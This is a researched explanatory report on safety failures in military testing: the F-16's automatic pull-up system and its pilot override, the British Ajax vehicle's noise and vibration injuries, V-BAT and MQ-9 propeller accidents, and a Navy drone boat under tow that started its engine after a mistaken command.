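Auto GCAS overrides the pilot, but pilots wanted to be able to override it too. The first test versions always allowed this. In remarks quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, Skoog said the problem was that even a slight push in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum height. A disoriented pilot is likely to make that mistake because he may believe he is climbing when he is diving.

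The engineers had to let an alert pilot stop a mistaken recovery while preventing a confused pilot from interfering with a correct one. Lockheed Martin confirms that the finished system has a pilot override but does not describe how the override works. Pilots can also switch the system off beforehand. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 11-2F-16, Volume 3* (2026) still makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and requires units to report automatic recoveries.

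For uncrewed weapons, the Department of Defense advises that a machine should never override human control. The F-16's automatic pull-up system, Auto GCAS, overrides the pilot for a few seconds at a time. This exception is reasonable because the pilot may be unconscious, and because the system can fly only one manoeuvre, at the last moment, before it returns control. Engineers class this as runtime assurance, which test teams now also use on aircraft flown by AI. Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out.

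### Aiming a jet at a mountain

Development began in 1984, and the first version used a radar altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height above the ground directly below but can't detect a ridge ahead. Engineers switched to digital maps in the early 1990s. In 1995, according to Skoog, the system saved the test aircraft from a crash.

The main test programme before production ran from 2009 to 2010 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Crews flew at the ground to test whether the aircraft would pull up automatically, in dives as steep as 90 degrees and sometimes upside down. Skoog's team measured the danger by time rather than distance, working out before each run how many seconds the crew would have to react if the automatic recovery failed to start.

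The test team simulated every run over smooth ground beforehand and began with a margin of at least four seconds. For runs that copied real accidents, they cut the margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, stopping sooner if the crew reached the limit of their comfort. Controllers on the ground monitored the aircraft's height, speed, dive angle and bank. On runs at Warlock Peak, they could call "abort" before the automatic recovery began. The pilot then pulled up by hand and squeezed the gun trigger, which on the test jet started a separate recovery that pilots can activate themselves.

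The programme ended in October 2010 after 103 flights. On the last flight, the jet flew so low that an engineer aboard saw dirt rising from the desert floor, but the system did not activate needlessly, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010).

Shapiro reports a total of 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the calculation used for missile termination systems, that many successes in a row show a reliability of at least 0.998 at 95 percent confidence. This is strong evidence that the system is reliable in the conditions the crews tested, but weaker evidence that it is reliable in real emergencies, because the test crews were awake and had checked their equipment beforehand.

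### The student pilot over Arizona

The system entered service in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard was flying over three miles up when he passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, shouted "Two, recover" over the radio three times. The system began the automatic recovery at about 8,700 feet (2,650 metres) and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016).

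The jet rolled upright and pulled out of the dive. Lockheed Martin reports that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. O'Sullivan learned what had happened only when he watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

Shapiro puts the lowest point at just under 4,400 feet, while *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) puts it at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro's figure is probably the height above sea level. If so, the jet lost about 1,300 metres during the recovery, more than ten times the loss in the worked example, because the student's jet was descending much faster.

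The automatic pull-up system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business says in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but a cockpit recording can show fairly clearly whether a pilot was in control when the jet pulled up. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

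### Crashes it cannot prevent

The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before. The system cannot prevent a crash if the pilot has switched it off or if it has shut itself down because of unreliable sensor data. It also does not detect other aircraft, so engineers developed a separate system for that.

Many older F-16s do not have the automatic pull-up system, because their analogue flight controls cannot take commands from its software without a new computer. Taiwan was still waiting to fit the system to its older jets when Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared off the island's east coast on the night of 6 January 2026. He had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or height, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*.

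The loss led to calls to install Auto GCAS faster, but the system might not have saved the pilot. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that it takes its data from the same mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. A single fault could therefore have left the pilot unable to tell where the ground was and also disabled Auto GCAS.

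## The Ajax armoured vehicle: trials halted by noise, vibration and illness

The F-16's automatic pull-up works because a computer can calculate the last safe moment to pull out of a dive. But noise and vibration usually do their harm over hours. A soldier in a loud, shaking vehicle can lose hearing or damage the nerves in his hands without any single jolt that should trigger an automatic shutoff. Someone has to add up each person's exposure and end the day's work when it reaches a limit, as the monitors at Bikini tried to do with radiation.

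The British Army faced this problem with Ajax, a family of six tracked armoured vehicles. The main version carries a 40-millimetre cannon and does reconnaissance, while the others do jobs such as carrying troops and recovering broken-down vehicles. General Dynamics, an American company, builds them through its British subsidiary in Merthyr Tydfil, Wales. The Ministry of Defence ordered 589 in 2014, and manufacture overlapped with testing of the design. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), the ministry had paid £3.167 billion of a £5.522 billion contract by December 2021, but the Army had received only 26 vehicles and the programme was four years late.

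### How long a crew may stay in a shaking vehicle

The contract required Ajax to meet the ordinary British regulations on noise and vibration at work, which date from 2005. The vibration rule converts each person's exposure into an equivalent eight-hour day:

A(8) = a × √(T/8).

Here a is the average acceleration of the vibration in metres per second squared, and T is the number of hours the person is exposed to it. For hand and arm vibration, an employer must take steps to reduce exposure once A(8) reaches 2.5, the *action value*. No one's A(8) may exceed 5, the *limit value*.

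Rearranging the formula gives the time at which a crew reaches either value:

T = 8 × (value ÷ a)².

At a vibration of 10 m/s², the crew reaches the action value after 8 × (2.5 ÷ 10)² = 0.5 hours and the limit after 8 × (5 ÷ 10)² = 2 hours. The commander should order them out at the two-hour limit, even if they feel well and the test is unfinished.

This stopping rule is only as accurate as the figure for a. If someone estimates the vibration at 5 when it is really 10, the crew could work a full eight hours, four times as long as they should, and end the day with twice the legal limit of exposure.

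Vibration that reaches the whole body through the seat and floor has a lower action value, 0.5, and a limit of 1.15. In December 2020 the Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine reported that in the worst case a crew might pass this limit in about one hour. By the same formula, that implies a vibration of about 3.3, and the crew would pass the action value in about 11 minutes.

The noise limit is 87 decibels at the ear, averaged over the day. Maximum levels in Ajax were around 117 decibels. Every 3-decibel increase doubles the sound energy, so a 30-decibel increase multiplies it by about a thousand. A person with no ear protection in a steady 117 decibels would reach the daily limit in about 29 seconds. The crews therefore depended heavily on their headsets to protect their hearing.

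### The halts of 2020 and 2021

David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health and safety, reconstructed the trials in the ministry's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). He severely criticised the ministry, although his team worked for it.

The ministry issued its first safety notice about Ajax's vibration in December 2018, after soldiers suffered motion sickness in company trials. Crews were to use a General Dynamics calculator to work out how long they could safely be exposed. The calculator was based on a fairly small set of data, mostly the company's own. The notice also called for a redesign to reduce vibration in the longer term. King found no evidence that anyone made an engineering fix during the period when soldiers may have been exposed to too much noise and vibration.

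Soldiers first spent long periods in the vehicles during rehearsals that began in October 2019, and whole-body vibration exceeded the limit on each of the first three days. The Army's Armoured Trials and Development Unit asked for measuring instruments in every vehicle. General Dynamics agreed in December that they were needed, but King found no evidence that it installed any. The calculator was still in use when the formal trials began on 9 March 2020.

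| Date | What stopped | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020 | Qualification trials | The COVID-19 pandemic | Trials resumed on 22 June |
| 24 September 2020 | Reliability trials planned for January 2021 | The trials unit wanted to know the cause of the noise and vibration first | Another regiment kept training in Ajax until 6 November |
| 9 November 2020 | All work with engines running or intercom headsets on | Tests found that production vehicles had the same noise problem as early ones | Essential maintenance resumed within days, and trials in February 2021 |
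| 25 June 2021 | All use of the vehicles | More soldiers reported noise exposure | Ajax had passed new user trials by January 2023 |

The first verified symptoms appeared between the first two halts. In July 2020 five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible effects of vibration, and the ministry limited how long anyone could spend in a moving vehicle in 24 hours. Three more reported possible hearing loss in August. In September the Institute of Naval Medicine suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but nobody did so.

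By 9 December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people with exposure to Ajax's noise and vibration:

- 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health.
- 17 were still under specialist care.
- 11 had a recommendation for long-term limits on their exposure to noise. Seven of them had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax, and four developed them while doing so.
- 4 had left the forces, some of them for reasons related to hearing loss.
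- 40 had declined an assessment or had not yet attended one.

King thought Ajax might have contributed to the hearing loss but could not establish that it had. Nobody had been medically discharged because of vibration. Lasting injuries therefore seem to have been uncommon, but the total could be higher because 40 people had not been assessed.

### Why the trials went on after the trials unit objected

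In December 2019 someone in the trials unit warned that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration". The next month the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency, warned that the company's calculator might be giving figures that were too low. In February 2020, a few weeks before the trials began, the unit's commander advised against holding them under the existing controls and called it "unethical" to rely on unverified company data.

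One reason was that the commander's February letter went up the ordinary chain of command. The commander was a *duty holder*, an officer who is personally accountable for reducing risks to life and can refer a danger to a more senior duty holder. The next duty holder told King that he first heard about noise and vibration in September. In June 2021 the unit used the duty-holder route, and the ministry stopped all use of the vehicles nine days later. By then many more soldiers had reported symptoms, so the route cannot be the whole explanation. King thought the February letter was clear enough to have led to action anyway.

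The trials unit also accepted a compromise that let crew members stop a trial if they were worried that they had symptoms of vibration. This was a weak safeguard, because symptoms come after the exposure that causes them, and a soldier may not notice that he is losing his hearing. King also found that the Army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such discomfort, which would have made them slower to stop a trial.

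General Dynamics and the ministry's buying agency, Defence Equipment and Support, signed the safety case, which set out why the vehicles were safe enough for these trials. The Army did not sign it because the ministry had not yet formally taken over the vehicles. The agency also failed to tell the Army accurately what the research laboratory and other experts thought, so the Army decided without some of the best evidence against going ahead.

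Reports of harm were scattered too. The trials unit kept a spreadsheet that listed 75 cases of symptoms or possible injury between June 2020 and June 2021. The Army's central incident office had received reports of only 12 incidents by November 2020. A joint safety panel discussed twisted ankles and trapped fingers in the winter before the trials, but its minutes mention no possible injuries from noise or vibration. In May 2020 the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal regulator, issued a report titled "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX" and withdrew it three days later because of doubts about its evidence and a lack of consultation. The doubts may have been justified, but the withdrawal removed a warning from outside the programme two months before the first soldiers fell ill.

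The ministry later asked Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, to examine how it handled such warnings. Sheldon (2023), in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, found that managers too easily dismissed people on the "shopfloor", some of whom went outside their chain of command to be heard. Staff often waited for firm evidence before telling their seniors about a problem, although the seniors would have wanted to know earlier. Officials also treated the July 2020 target for having the first vehicles ready for operations as "immovable". Delaying the trials when the commander objected in February would have put that target at risk.

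King concluded that no single warning was necessarily enough to stop the trials, but that together they were. The Army and the buying agency kept asking for more data, which let the programme continue while soldiers stayed in the vehicles. They could have collected the data more safely by fitting instruments first and making short runs, using the formula to set each crew's time. King recommended live measurements in the vehicle and on the soldiers in all future trials of armoured vehicles, so that commanders could stop before exposure became harmful.

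Because production overlapped with testing, the Household Cavalry began training in newly delivered vehicles in September 2020, which put more people at risk from a fault the trials were supposed to find. Ministers did not hear about the problem until November, and the programme's quarterly reports left it out until March 2021. When asked in Parliament about the omission, the procurement minister replied that it was normal to deal with technical challenges such as noise and vibration at that stage (Quin, 2022, *Ajax Vehicles*). That is true of prototypes, but it does not explain why the reports omitted a problem that had stopped the trials.

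### What the ministry and General Dynamics said

In a December 2021 statement, the ministry told MPs that General Dynamics had supplied vehicles with noise and vibration above the statutory limit, and that ministry staff had repeatedly failed to act on warnings from experts and soldiers (Parallel Parliament, 2021). It maintained that the vehicle was not fit for purpose and did not meet the contract.

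General Dynamics stated in internal notices in 2014 and 2016 that existing precautions dealt adequately with the remaining risk from noise. During the trials, its own crews insisted that they had not experienced the problems soldiers described. The company seems to have first acknowledged the noise to outsiders after specialists it had hired at the University of Southampton reported in December 2020 that the noise was excessive.

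Headsets may explain part of the disagreement. Before the trials, soldiers switched from Bluetooth headsets supplied by General Dynamics to the Army's standard model, which apparently blocked less noise than expected when connected to Ajax's communications system. The contract made General Dynamics responsible for making the standard headset work with that system, but officials were unsure who in the ministry should check this. The headsets cannot explain the vibration, which the Institute of Naval Medicine measured independently.

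Neither inquiry settled who was at fault under the contract. King did no legal analysis, and Sheldon's instructions kept him from judging the company. Sheldon found errors of judgement and "optimism bias" within the ministry, but no misconduct. The ministry accepted 15 of his 24 recommendations outright and the other nine in principle, according to Cartlidge's *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*.

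### Soldiers fall ill again in November 2025

In January 2023 the Ministry of Defence's most senior official told MPs that the ministry had found a workable solution to the noise and vibration. On 5 November 2025 the minister for defence readiness, Luke Pollard, declared that Ajax had reached *initial operating capability*, the point at which the Army can first use new equipment on operations. The day before, he had taken the unusual step of asking the heads of the programme and the Army whether the vehicle was safe, and they had reassured him, as Felstead (2026) reports in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*.

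Just over a week later, the Army took Ajax to Salisbury Plain for Exercise Titan Storm and had to stop after eight days. Some soldiers reportedly came out of the vehicles vomiting or shaking uncontrollably, according to The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback*. Portal Obronny's *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?* reports that they had spent 10 to 15 hours inside. If that was in one day, staying within the limit would have required whole-body vibration below about 1.03 metres per second squared for the 10-hour crews and 0.84 for the 15-hour crews. Crews within the limit could still have had motion sickness, which comes from slower swaying that the formula does not include.

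The ministry first counted 35 soldiers with symptoms and later attributed two of those cases to something other than Ajax, which is probably why most later accounts give 33. Five were still under medical review in March 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *Unrealistic expectations placed on Ajax crews says PAC*, but by late April all had returned to service.

UA.News' *Britain increases Ajax program funding by $2.9 billion* reports that Pollard paused training with Ajax for two weeks. Trials continued until another soldier reported symptoms a few weeks later, when the ministry stopped them too. It suspended Ajax's operational status and removed the head of the programme after a review found that ministers had received incomplete information about the risks. The papers sent to them called the vehicle safe but did not convey the combined significance of the injuries and earlier problems.

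The Army's safety investigators reported in April 2026 that they had found no single cause. They pointed to tracks at the wrong tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, and cold. King had already listed track tension and insecure bolts among the sources of noise and vibration in 2021.

A month before the investigators' findings came out, a general from the buying agency told MPs that there were no safety concerns "when maintained and operated as designed", according to Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army's Ajax*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee replied that the ministry was placing unrealistic expectations on soldiers while it had still not solved the underlying problem. The committee has the better argument, because if a slack track or a missing bolt can help make a crew ill, their health depends on somebody checking the vehicle correctly every time, and safety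 engineers rank such procedures below almost every other safeguard.

Pollard announced a phased restart on 28 April. The Army left all 23 Titan Storm vehicles out of the restart, and later phases were to include better heating and air filtration. The ministry also plans to fit an automatic track tensioner if it passes its trials. The tensioner would replace a maintenance task with an engineered safeguard.

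Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's infrastructure authority, published a wider review on 30 November 2026. He found that Ajax was well short of the quality needed for operations when Pollard declared it ready, and that leaders had often disregarded their staff's concerns. Some soldiers felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden dangers from ministers. Although the programme's leadership had completely changed, he found many of the failings that Sheldon had described three years earlier, and he concluded that the ministry's culture and systems had caused them.

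The government is keeping Ajax. On the day of Simcock's review, it added £2.2 billion to the budget, mainly for maintenance and support, bringing the total to £8.5 billion, according to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. General Dynamics described the money to The Telegraph as a long-term contract to maintain and upgrade the fleet, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). The company now reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality. Soldiers have resumed limited training, and Pollard says their next steps will depend on evidence, not deadlines. The last vehicles are due in 2029.

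## Propeller injuries in tests of the V-BAT and MQ-9 drones

The soldiers who fell ill during the Ajax trials were inside the vehicle. Remote control protects a drone's pilot, but not the people who work beside the aircraft to load its weapons, take readings and sometimes steady it as it lands. Between 2023 and 2026, propellers killed a test engineer in California and maimed two naval personnel who were working with a different drone.

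### A drone that lands on its tail

The V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone made by Shield AI, an American company that bought the original manufacturer, Martin UAV, in 2021. It is 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) long, weighs about 120 pounds (54 kilograms) and costs about $1 million. All its thrust comes from a single propeller at the tail, inside a short tube called a duct.

1. The crew stands the drone upright, with its nose in the air and its weight on four struts beneath the duct.
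2. The propeller lifts it straight up.
3. The drone tips over into level flight, and its wings take the weight. The change takes less than 15 seconds, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines launch spy drone from warship*.
4. To land, it swings upright again, hovers and lowers itself onto the struts.

This lets two people operate it from a small deck without a runway or catapult. The drawback is that a tall, narrow object falls over easily. It topples once its centre of gravity passes beyond its base, at an angle of

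arctan(distance from the centre line to the edge of the base ÷ height of the centre of gravity).

With made-up dimensions of 0.3 metres and 1.2 metres, the angle is about 14 degrees. A gust, a rolling deck and sideways drift at touchdown could together produce that much tilt. Moving the edge of the base out to 0.45 metres would raise the angle to about 21 degrees.

Earlier V-BATs needed a person to help them launch and land, and people seem to have been comfortable touching one in flight. Employees could shove the drone as it hovered near the ground, and it would straighten up and return to its position, according to ASME's *Drone Deploys in Just Minutes but Flies for Hours*. UST Media reported that its makers also presented the duct around the propeller as a safety feature for people nearby. The duct protects someone who brushes against its side, but its ends are open to let air through,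 so a hand that grabs the rim can reach the propeller.

### The sailor injured in April 2024

In April 2024, during a demonstration for the US Navy, a V-BAT's propeller partly severed three fingers of a service member who was helping with a landing. CFO Dive reports that he approached the drone as it came down. Live in the Future, a secondary source, adds that the drone was tipping over and he rushed to catch it. The phone signal at the site was so poor that it took 45 minutes to reach emergency services. By the same account, the Navy's investigators found that Shield AI's preflight briefing "lacked sufficient emergency procedures".

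People try to catch something that is about to fall almost by reflex, and wanting to save a million-dollar aircraft makes the reflex stronger. A briefing would have to tell them to let the drone fall. It should also have covered how to call an ambulance, which someone could have checked by trying a phone before the first flight.

Shield AI made three changes that DroneXL lists. They belong at different levels of the standard order of preference among safeguards:

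- **Launch and landing without a handler.** This is the best of the three, because it redesigns the job so that nobody needs to be within reach. The propeller is as dangerous as before to anyone who approaches anyway.
- **New landing gear.** This is also a design change. If it makes the drone less likely to tip, people will have less reason to grab it.
- **Warning stickers near the propeller.** Signs rank last. A person lunging at a falling drone will not stop to read one.

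None of these is an engineered safeguard, such as a sensor that cuts the engine if the drone leans too far after touching down. The blades would still take time to stop, so such a sensor would work best with a rule to stand clear.

Shield AI's finance chief, Kingsley Afemikhe, denied that the company had overlooked safety. He told CFO Dive that it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the V-BAT's safety and reliability and had passed two government safety audits since the accident. He also said that V-BATs operated by the company had been fully ready for their missions 98.6 percent of the time. The audits are relevant to safety, but the readiness figure is not, because a drone can be ready to fly and still endanger people near it.

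### The Romanian officer injured in May 2026

On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller caught the hand of a Romanian naval officer during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas, severing two of her fingers and fracturing a third. Surgeons in New Orleans operated twice to reattach the fingers, but her condition worsened, and she was still in a military hospital in Maryland on 25 May. Jeans revealed the accident on 5 June in *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, an investigation for Reuters.

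Shield AI said the accident resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not disclose which procedure was violated or who violated it. Romania's defence ministry, still investigating, said it was too early to decide who was at fault or whether anyone could have prevented the accident. It is also unclear why the officer's hand was near the propeller when the drone no longer needed a handler.

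The company had used a similar defence before. After the 2024 accident, its co-founder Brandon Tseng said the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. That record would exclude almost any propeller injury, because no trained procedure involves touching the spinning blades. The defence is also weak if the Navy was right that the 2024 briefing lacked emergency procedures. Even if the Romanian officer did break a rule, two similar injuries in just over two years suggest that the rules did not protect people well enough.

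### Crash counts and a whistleblower

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. The company did not comment on that figure, but said its customers had reported only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that such mishaps were common for this kind of drone. DroneXL notes that both numbers can be true because they describe different fleets.

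Shield AI also said the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If that total includes test flights, it allows a rough estimate. Suppose, very generously, that the company's own fleet flew all those hours in the 18 months when it lost 50 drones:

18,000 ÷ 50 = 360 hours per loss.

The real interval must be shorter. Test fleets exist to expose faults, so some losses are normal, and a crash in an empty desert hurts nobody. In April 2025, for example, a V-BAT lost engine power on a test flight in Arizona after a throttle part malfunctioned, and nobody was injured, according to a federal accident record reproduced in Adam Report's *Loss of engine power (total)* (2025). The crash count is therefore evidence about the drone's reliability, but only weak evidence about the danger from its propeller.

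A July 2025 test put people at risk in the air when a V-BAT failed to detect a nearby Cessna. Two employees were flying the plane to see whether the drone would detect and avoid it, and they had to steer out of the drone's way. Two people told Reuters that the young son of one of the employees was also aboard. The plane should have carried only people taking part in the test.

Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges that Shield AI fired him for raising concerns about air safety. In May 2026 he sued the company and one of its senior directors and filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Department of Labor. According to Jeans, Miller alleges that the company told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also accuses the company of falsifying or deleting data in its internal crash reports to make the drone look better to buyers. Shield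 AI said the claims lacked merit and that it would fight them.

These allegations come from one former employee, who is suing the company. Flight logs should show whether the allegation about Greece is true. The alleged changes to crash reports would be more serious for safety if true, because a navy deciding whether to stop flying a drone has to know how often it has failed and why.

### A test engineer killed beside an MQ-9

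The MQ-9A Reaper is a much larger armed drone, with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan and a propeller at the rear. On the evening of 7 September 2023, contractors were running one on the ground at Gray Butte Airfield in California to find out whether new software caused electrical interference between its systems. Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer, walked into the propeller while taking readings from the weapons under its wings. She died about an hour later.

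The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024) traces the accident to a change of instrument. In earlier tests, an engineer sat at a table beyond the wingspan with a briefcase-sized spectrum analyser. On 6 September the analyser was away for calibration, so the test director borrowed a handheld meter from the tool store. The meter had to be within two or three feet of each weapon.

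That night he tried it in a hangar with the engine off. He took a reading behind the right wing, walked behind the propeller and took another behind the left wing. Rodriguez-Cosme watched, and told a colleague that she was there to mimic him. The next day he told her to do the same thing. He later testified that he had told her to take readings at the wingtips or in front of the weapons, and to check in with the crew chief first. But investigators found no credible evidence that he had taught her how to approach a running aircraft.

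### Cones for the wrong hazard

The team had put cones at the wingtips and nose, and the aircraft's strobe lights were flashing. Both warned of radiation from its satellite antenna. Nothing on the ground marked the danger area around the propeller, and three diagrams in use at the airfield disagreed about how large it was:

- In the Air Force detachment's training slide, it was a strip of about 22 by 6 feet behind the tail, or 132 square feet.
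- In the technical order, a maintenance manual, it ran straight back from the wingtips for 50 feet. With a 66-foot wingspan, that is 3,300 square feet, 25 times as much.
- In a briefing by General Atomics, the manufacturer, it was a half circle reaching 150 feet from the tail, or roughly 35,000 square feet.

Investigators could confirm only that Rodriguez-Cosme had seen the smallest. The technical order prohibited her from being behind the wing while the propeller was turning, so she could not take the readings she had been told to take without breaking a rule meant to protect her.

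The briefing on 7 September should have covered 24 items but left out most of them. The test director did not mention the propeller, the keep-out zones, her role or a phrase for stopping the test. The written safety review rated the test low risk and did not list the propeller either, because the detachment normally left out hazards it considered standard for aircraft. The new meter should have triggered another review, but the director did not ask for one. At least four earlier attempts at the test had failed. The director replied, "We're going to run until we fall," when a colleague suggested cancelling this one too.

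Rodriguez-Cosme had no radio. She used her own phone to exchange text messages with the director, who did not tell the pilot or the crew chief that she was coming.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:51 p.m. | The director texts her to start |
| 7:53 | She replies that she is walking to the aircraft |
| 7:57:50 | After she passes a cone, the crew chief radios to ask whether the satellite link is on |
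| 7:57:54 | The control station replies that it is |
| 7:57:57 | The propeller strikes her |
| 7:57:59 | The crew chief radios "Kill, kill, kill, kill!" |
| 7:58:14 | He reaches the switch on the aircraft, and the engine slows |

The pilot and sensor operator thought "kill" referred to the satellite link, which the crew chief had just asked about, so they switched off the link and left the engine running. An agreed phrase would have stopped the engine sooner and let rescuers approach, but it would not have saved her, because the first order came two seconds after the propeller struck her. The crew chief remembered calling earlier, but the recordings and several witnesses contradict his account.

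He had a better chance to stop her when she walked past him. The test plan made him responsible for enforcing the keep-out zones, but he and the ground crew assumed that an engineer carrying a test device knew what she was doing. His first radio call was about radiation, probably because the cones, lights and briefing had all drawn his attention to that hazard.

Shouting could not warn her once she was behind the wing. Two investigators later walked her route in the same lighting, wearing the same hearing protection, while colleagues shouted at them. Even before they reached the weapon, they could hear only the aircraft. The spinning propeller was invisible from there. She was also looking down at the meter, whose light went out after 60 seconds unless she pressed a button.

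The president of the investigation board, Brigadier General Lance French, found that the accident was caused by her incorrect training and her loss of awareness of where she was, with poor communication and rushed testing as contributing factors. The finding about her awareness is accurate but the least useful for prevention, because she was following a route her trainer had shown her towards a propeller she could not pick out by sight or sound. Waiting for the spectrum analyser would have kept her outside the wingspan but delayed the test again.

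French made no recommendations in the published report, which came from a legal investigation. The Air Force also held a separate safety investigation, whose findings are not public. In a 2024 talk published by Flight Test Safety, the chief of safety at Edwards Air Force Base said that, in his personal view, colleagues should have spoken up and the crew chief should have stopped her. Audience members stressed the need for radios and for words with one agreed meaning. One asked about tying workers to a rope or chain too short to reach the danger area. Only this suggestion did not depend on somebody noticing the danger, although a slack rope near a propeller would also be a risk.

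### Which accidents led to a halt

The Navy grounded all its V-BATs for two weeks after the April 2024 injury, according to Live in the Future. Two weeks is enough time to rewrite a briefing, but probably not to design and test new landing gear, so crews may have resumed flying with the old gear. The accident delayed sales for longer. Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, said many potential customers had put off their decisions, and Fortune (2025) reported that the accident had hurt the company's 2024 revenue.

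Shield AI itself stopped V-BAT flights for several weeks in February 2026 because of a series of crashes, not a propeller injury. One crash started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres in Texas.

Reuters did not report a halt after the Romanian officer lost her fingers that May. Romania kept its $30 million contract for the V-BAT, and Poland signed its own contract in June, according to Bahtić's *Poland orders Shield AI’s V-BAT drones for naval operations* (2026).

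The death at Gray Butte ended that evening's test, and the Air Force impounded the aircraft. Investigators did not mention a wider stand-down. Two months later, they ran another MQ-9 on the same parking spot for their re-enactment.

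## US Navy drone boats, 2025: a towed boat that started its engine

In June 2025, a towboat captain in California was towing a Navy drone boat that should not have been able to drive itself at the time. It accelerated, capsized his boat and threw him into the water. The drone boat was responding to a message that nobody had meant to send, unlike the drone that hit the *Chancellorsville*, which had failed to carry out an order to turn.

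The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme begun in 2023 to buy thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot (5-metre) speedboat from BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. It can carry up to 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) and travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Either a remote operator or autonomy software can steer it. The Pentagon was trying out versions of this software from two American defence companies, L3Harris and Anduril.

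### Three minutes at Channel Islands Harbor

On the afternoon of 23 June, towboats began pulling the drone boats out of the harbour. Katrina Manson describes what followed in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. A safety lock was supposed to keep that mode off until the drones were well out to sea.

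An operator on the dock then made what Manson calls a "fat-finger mistake" and sent one of the L3Harris boats a message that removed the lock. Autonomy mode came on, and at about 3:28 p.m. the boat lurched forward with the towline still attached. It sped up, slowed down and began swinging from one side of the towboat's bow to the other. The towboat rolled over, and its captain went into the water.

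The drone then turned and headed towards the towboat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of a second towboat drove his vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked the man up about three minutes after the drone first moved. He had no serious injury and declined medical attention.

The Navy ended the test early and held a safety stand-down for everyone involved, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. Manson blames a person. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software had failed as well, and that the boat's own systems had not communicated properly with the separate autonomy software.

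The accident is easier to explain if both accounts are right. Removing a lock should only make a mode available, just as unlocking a car doesn't start it. Either the mistaken message also switched autonomy mode on, or another part of the system had already requested that mode and only the lock was blocking it. In both cases, one mistake on the dock was enough to start a towed boat's engine, which is a weakness in the design as well as a human error.

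### A rule to keep clear, on a boat tied to another

In autonomy mode, the boat had to stay at least 80 metres from all other objects. That is a sensible rule at sea, where it leaves room to avoid a collision. A circle with a radius of 80 metres covers

π × 80² ≈ 20,100 square metres,

or nearly three football pitches. A marina has little open water on that scale, so the boat might well have driven off even if nobody had been towing it.

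The rope made the rule impossible to satisfy. If it was 20 metres long, for example, the drone would still be 60 metres too close to the towboat however hard it pulled, and the software would keep directing it to move away. A boat at the end of a tight rope can't move further away, but it can swing along an arc, which may explain the semicircles that Manson describes.

Swinging sideways was probably what made the pull so dangerous. A small boat resists a pull along its length much better than one from the side, which tips it over. With made-up figures, suppose the rope pulled sideways with a force of 5,000 newtons, at a point 0.8 metres above the level where the water resisted the hull. The tipping effect would be

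5,000 × 0.8 = 4,000 newton-metres,

about the same as five 80-kilogram people standing one metre off-centre on the same side.

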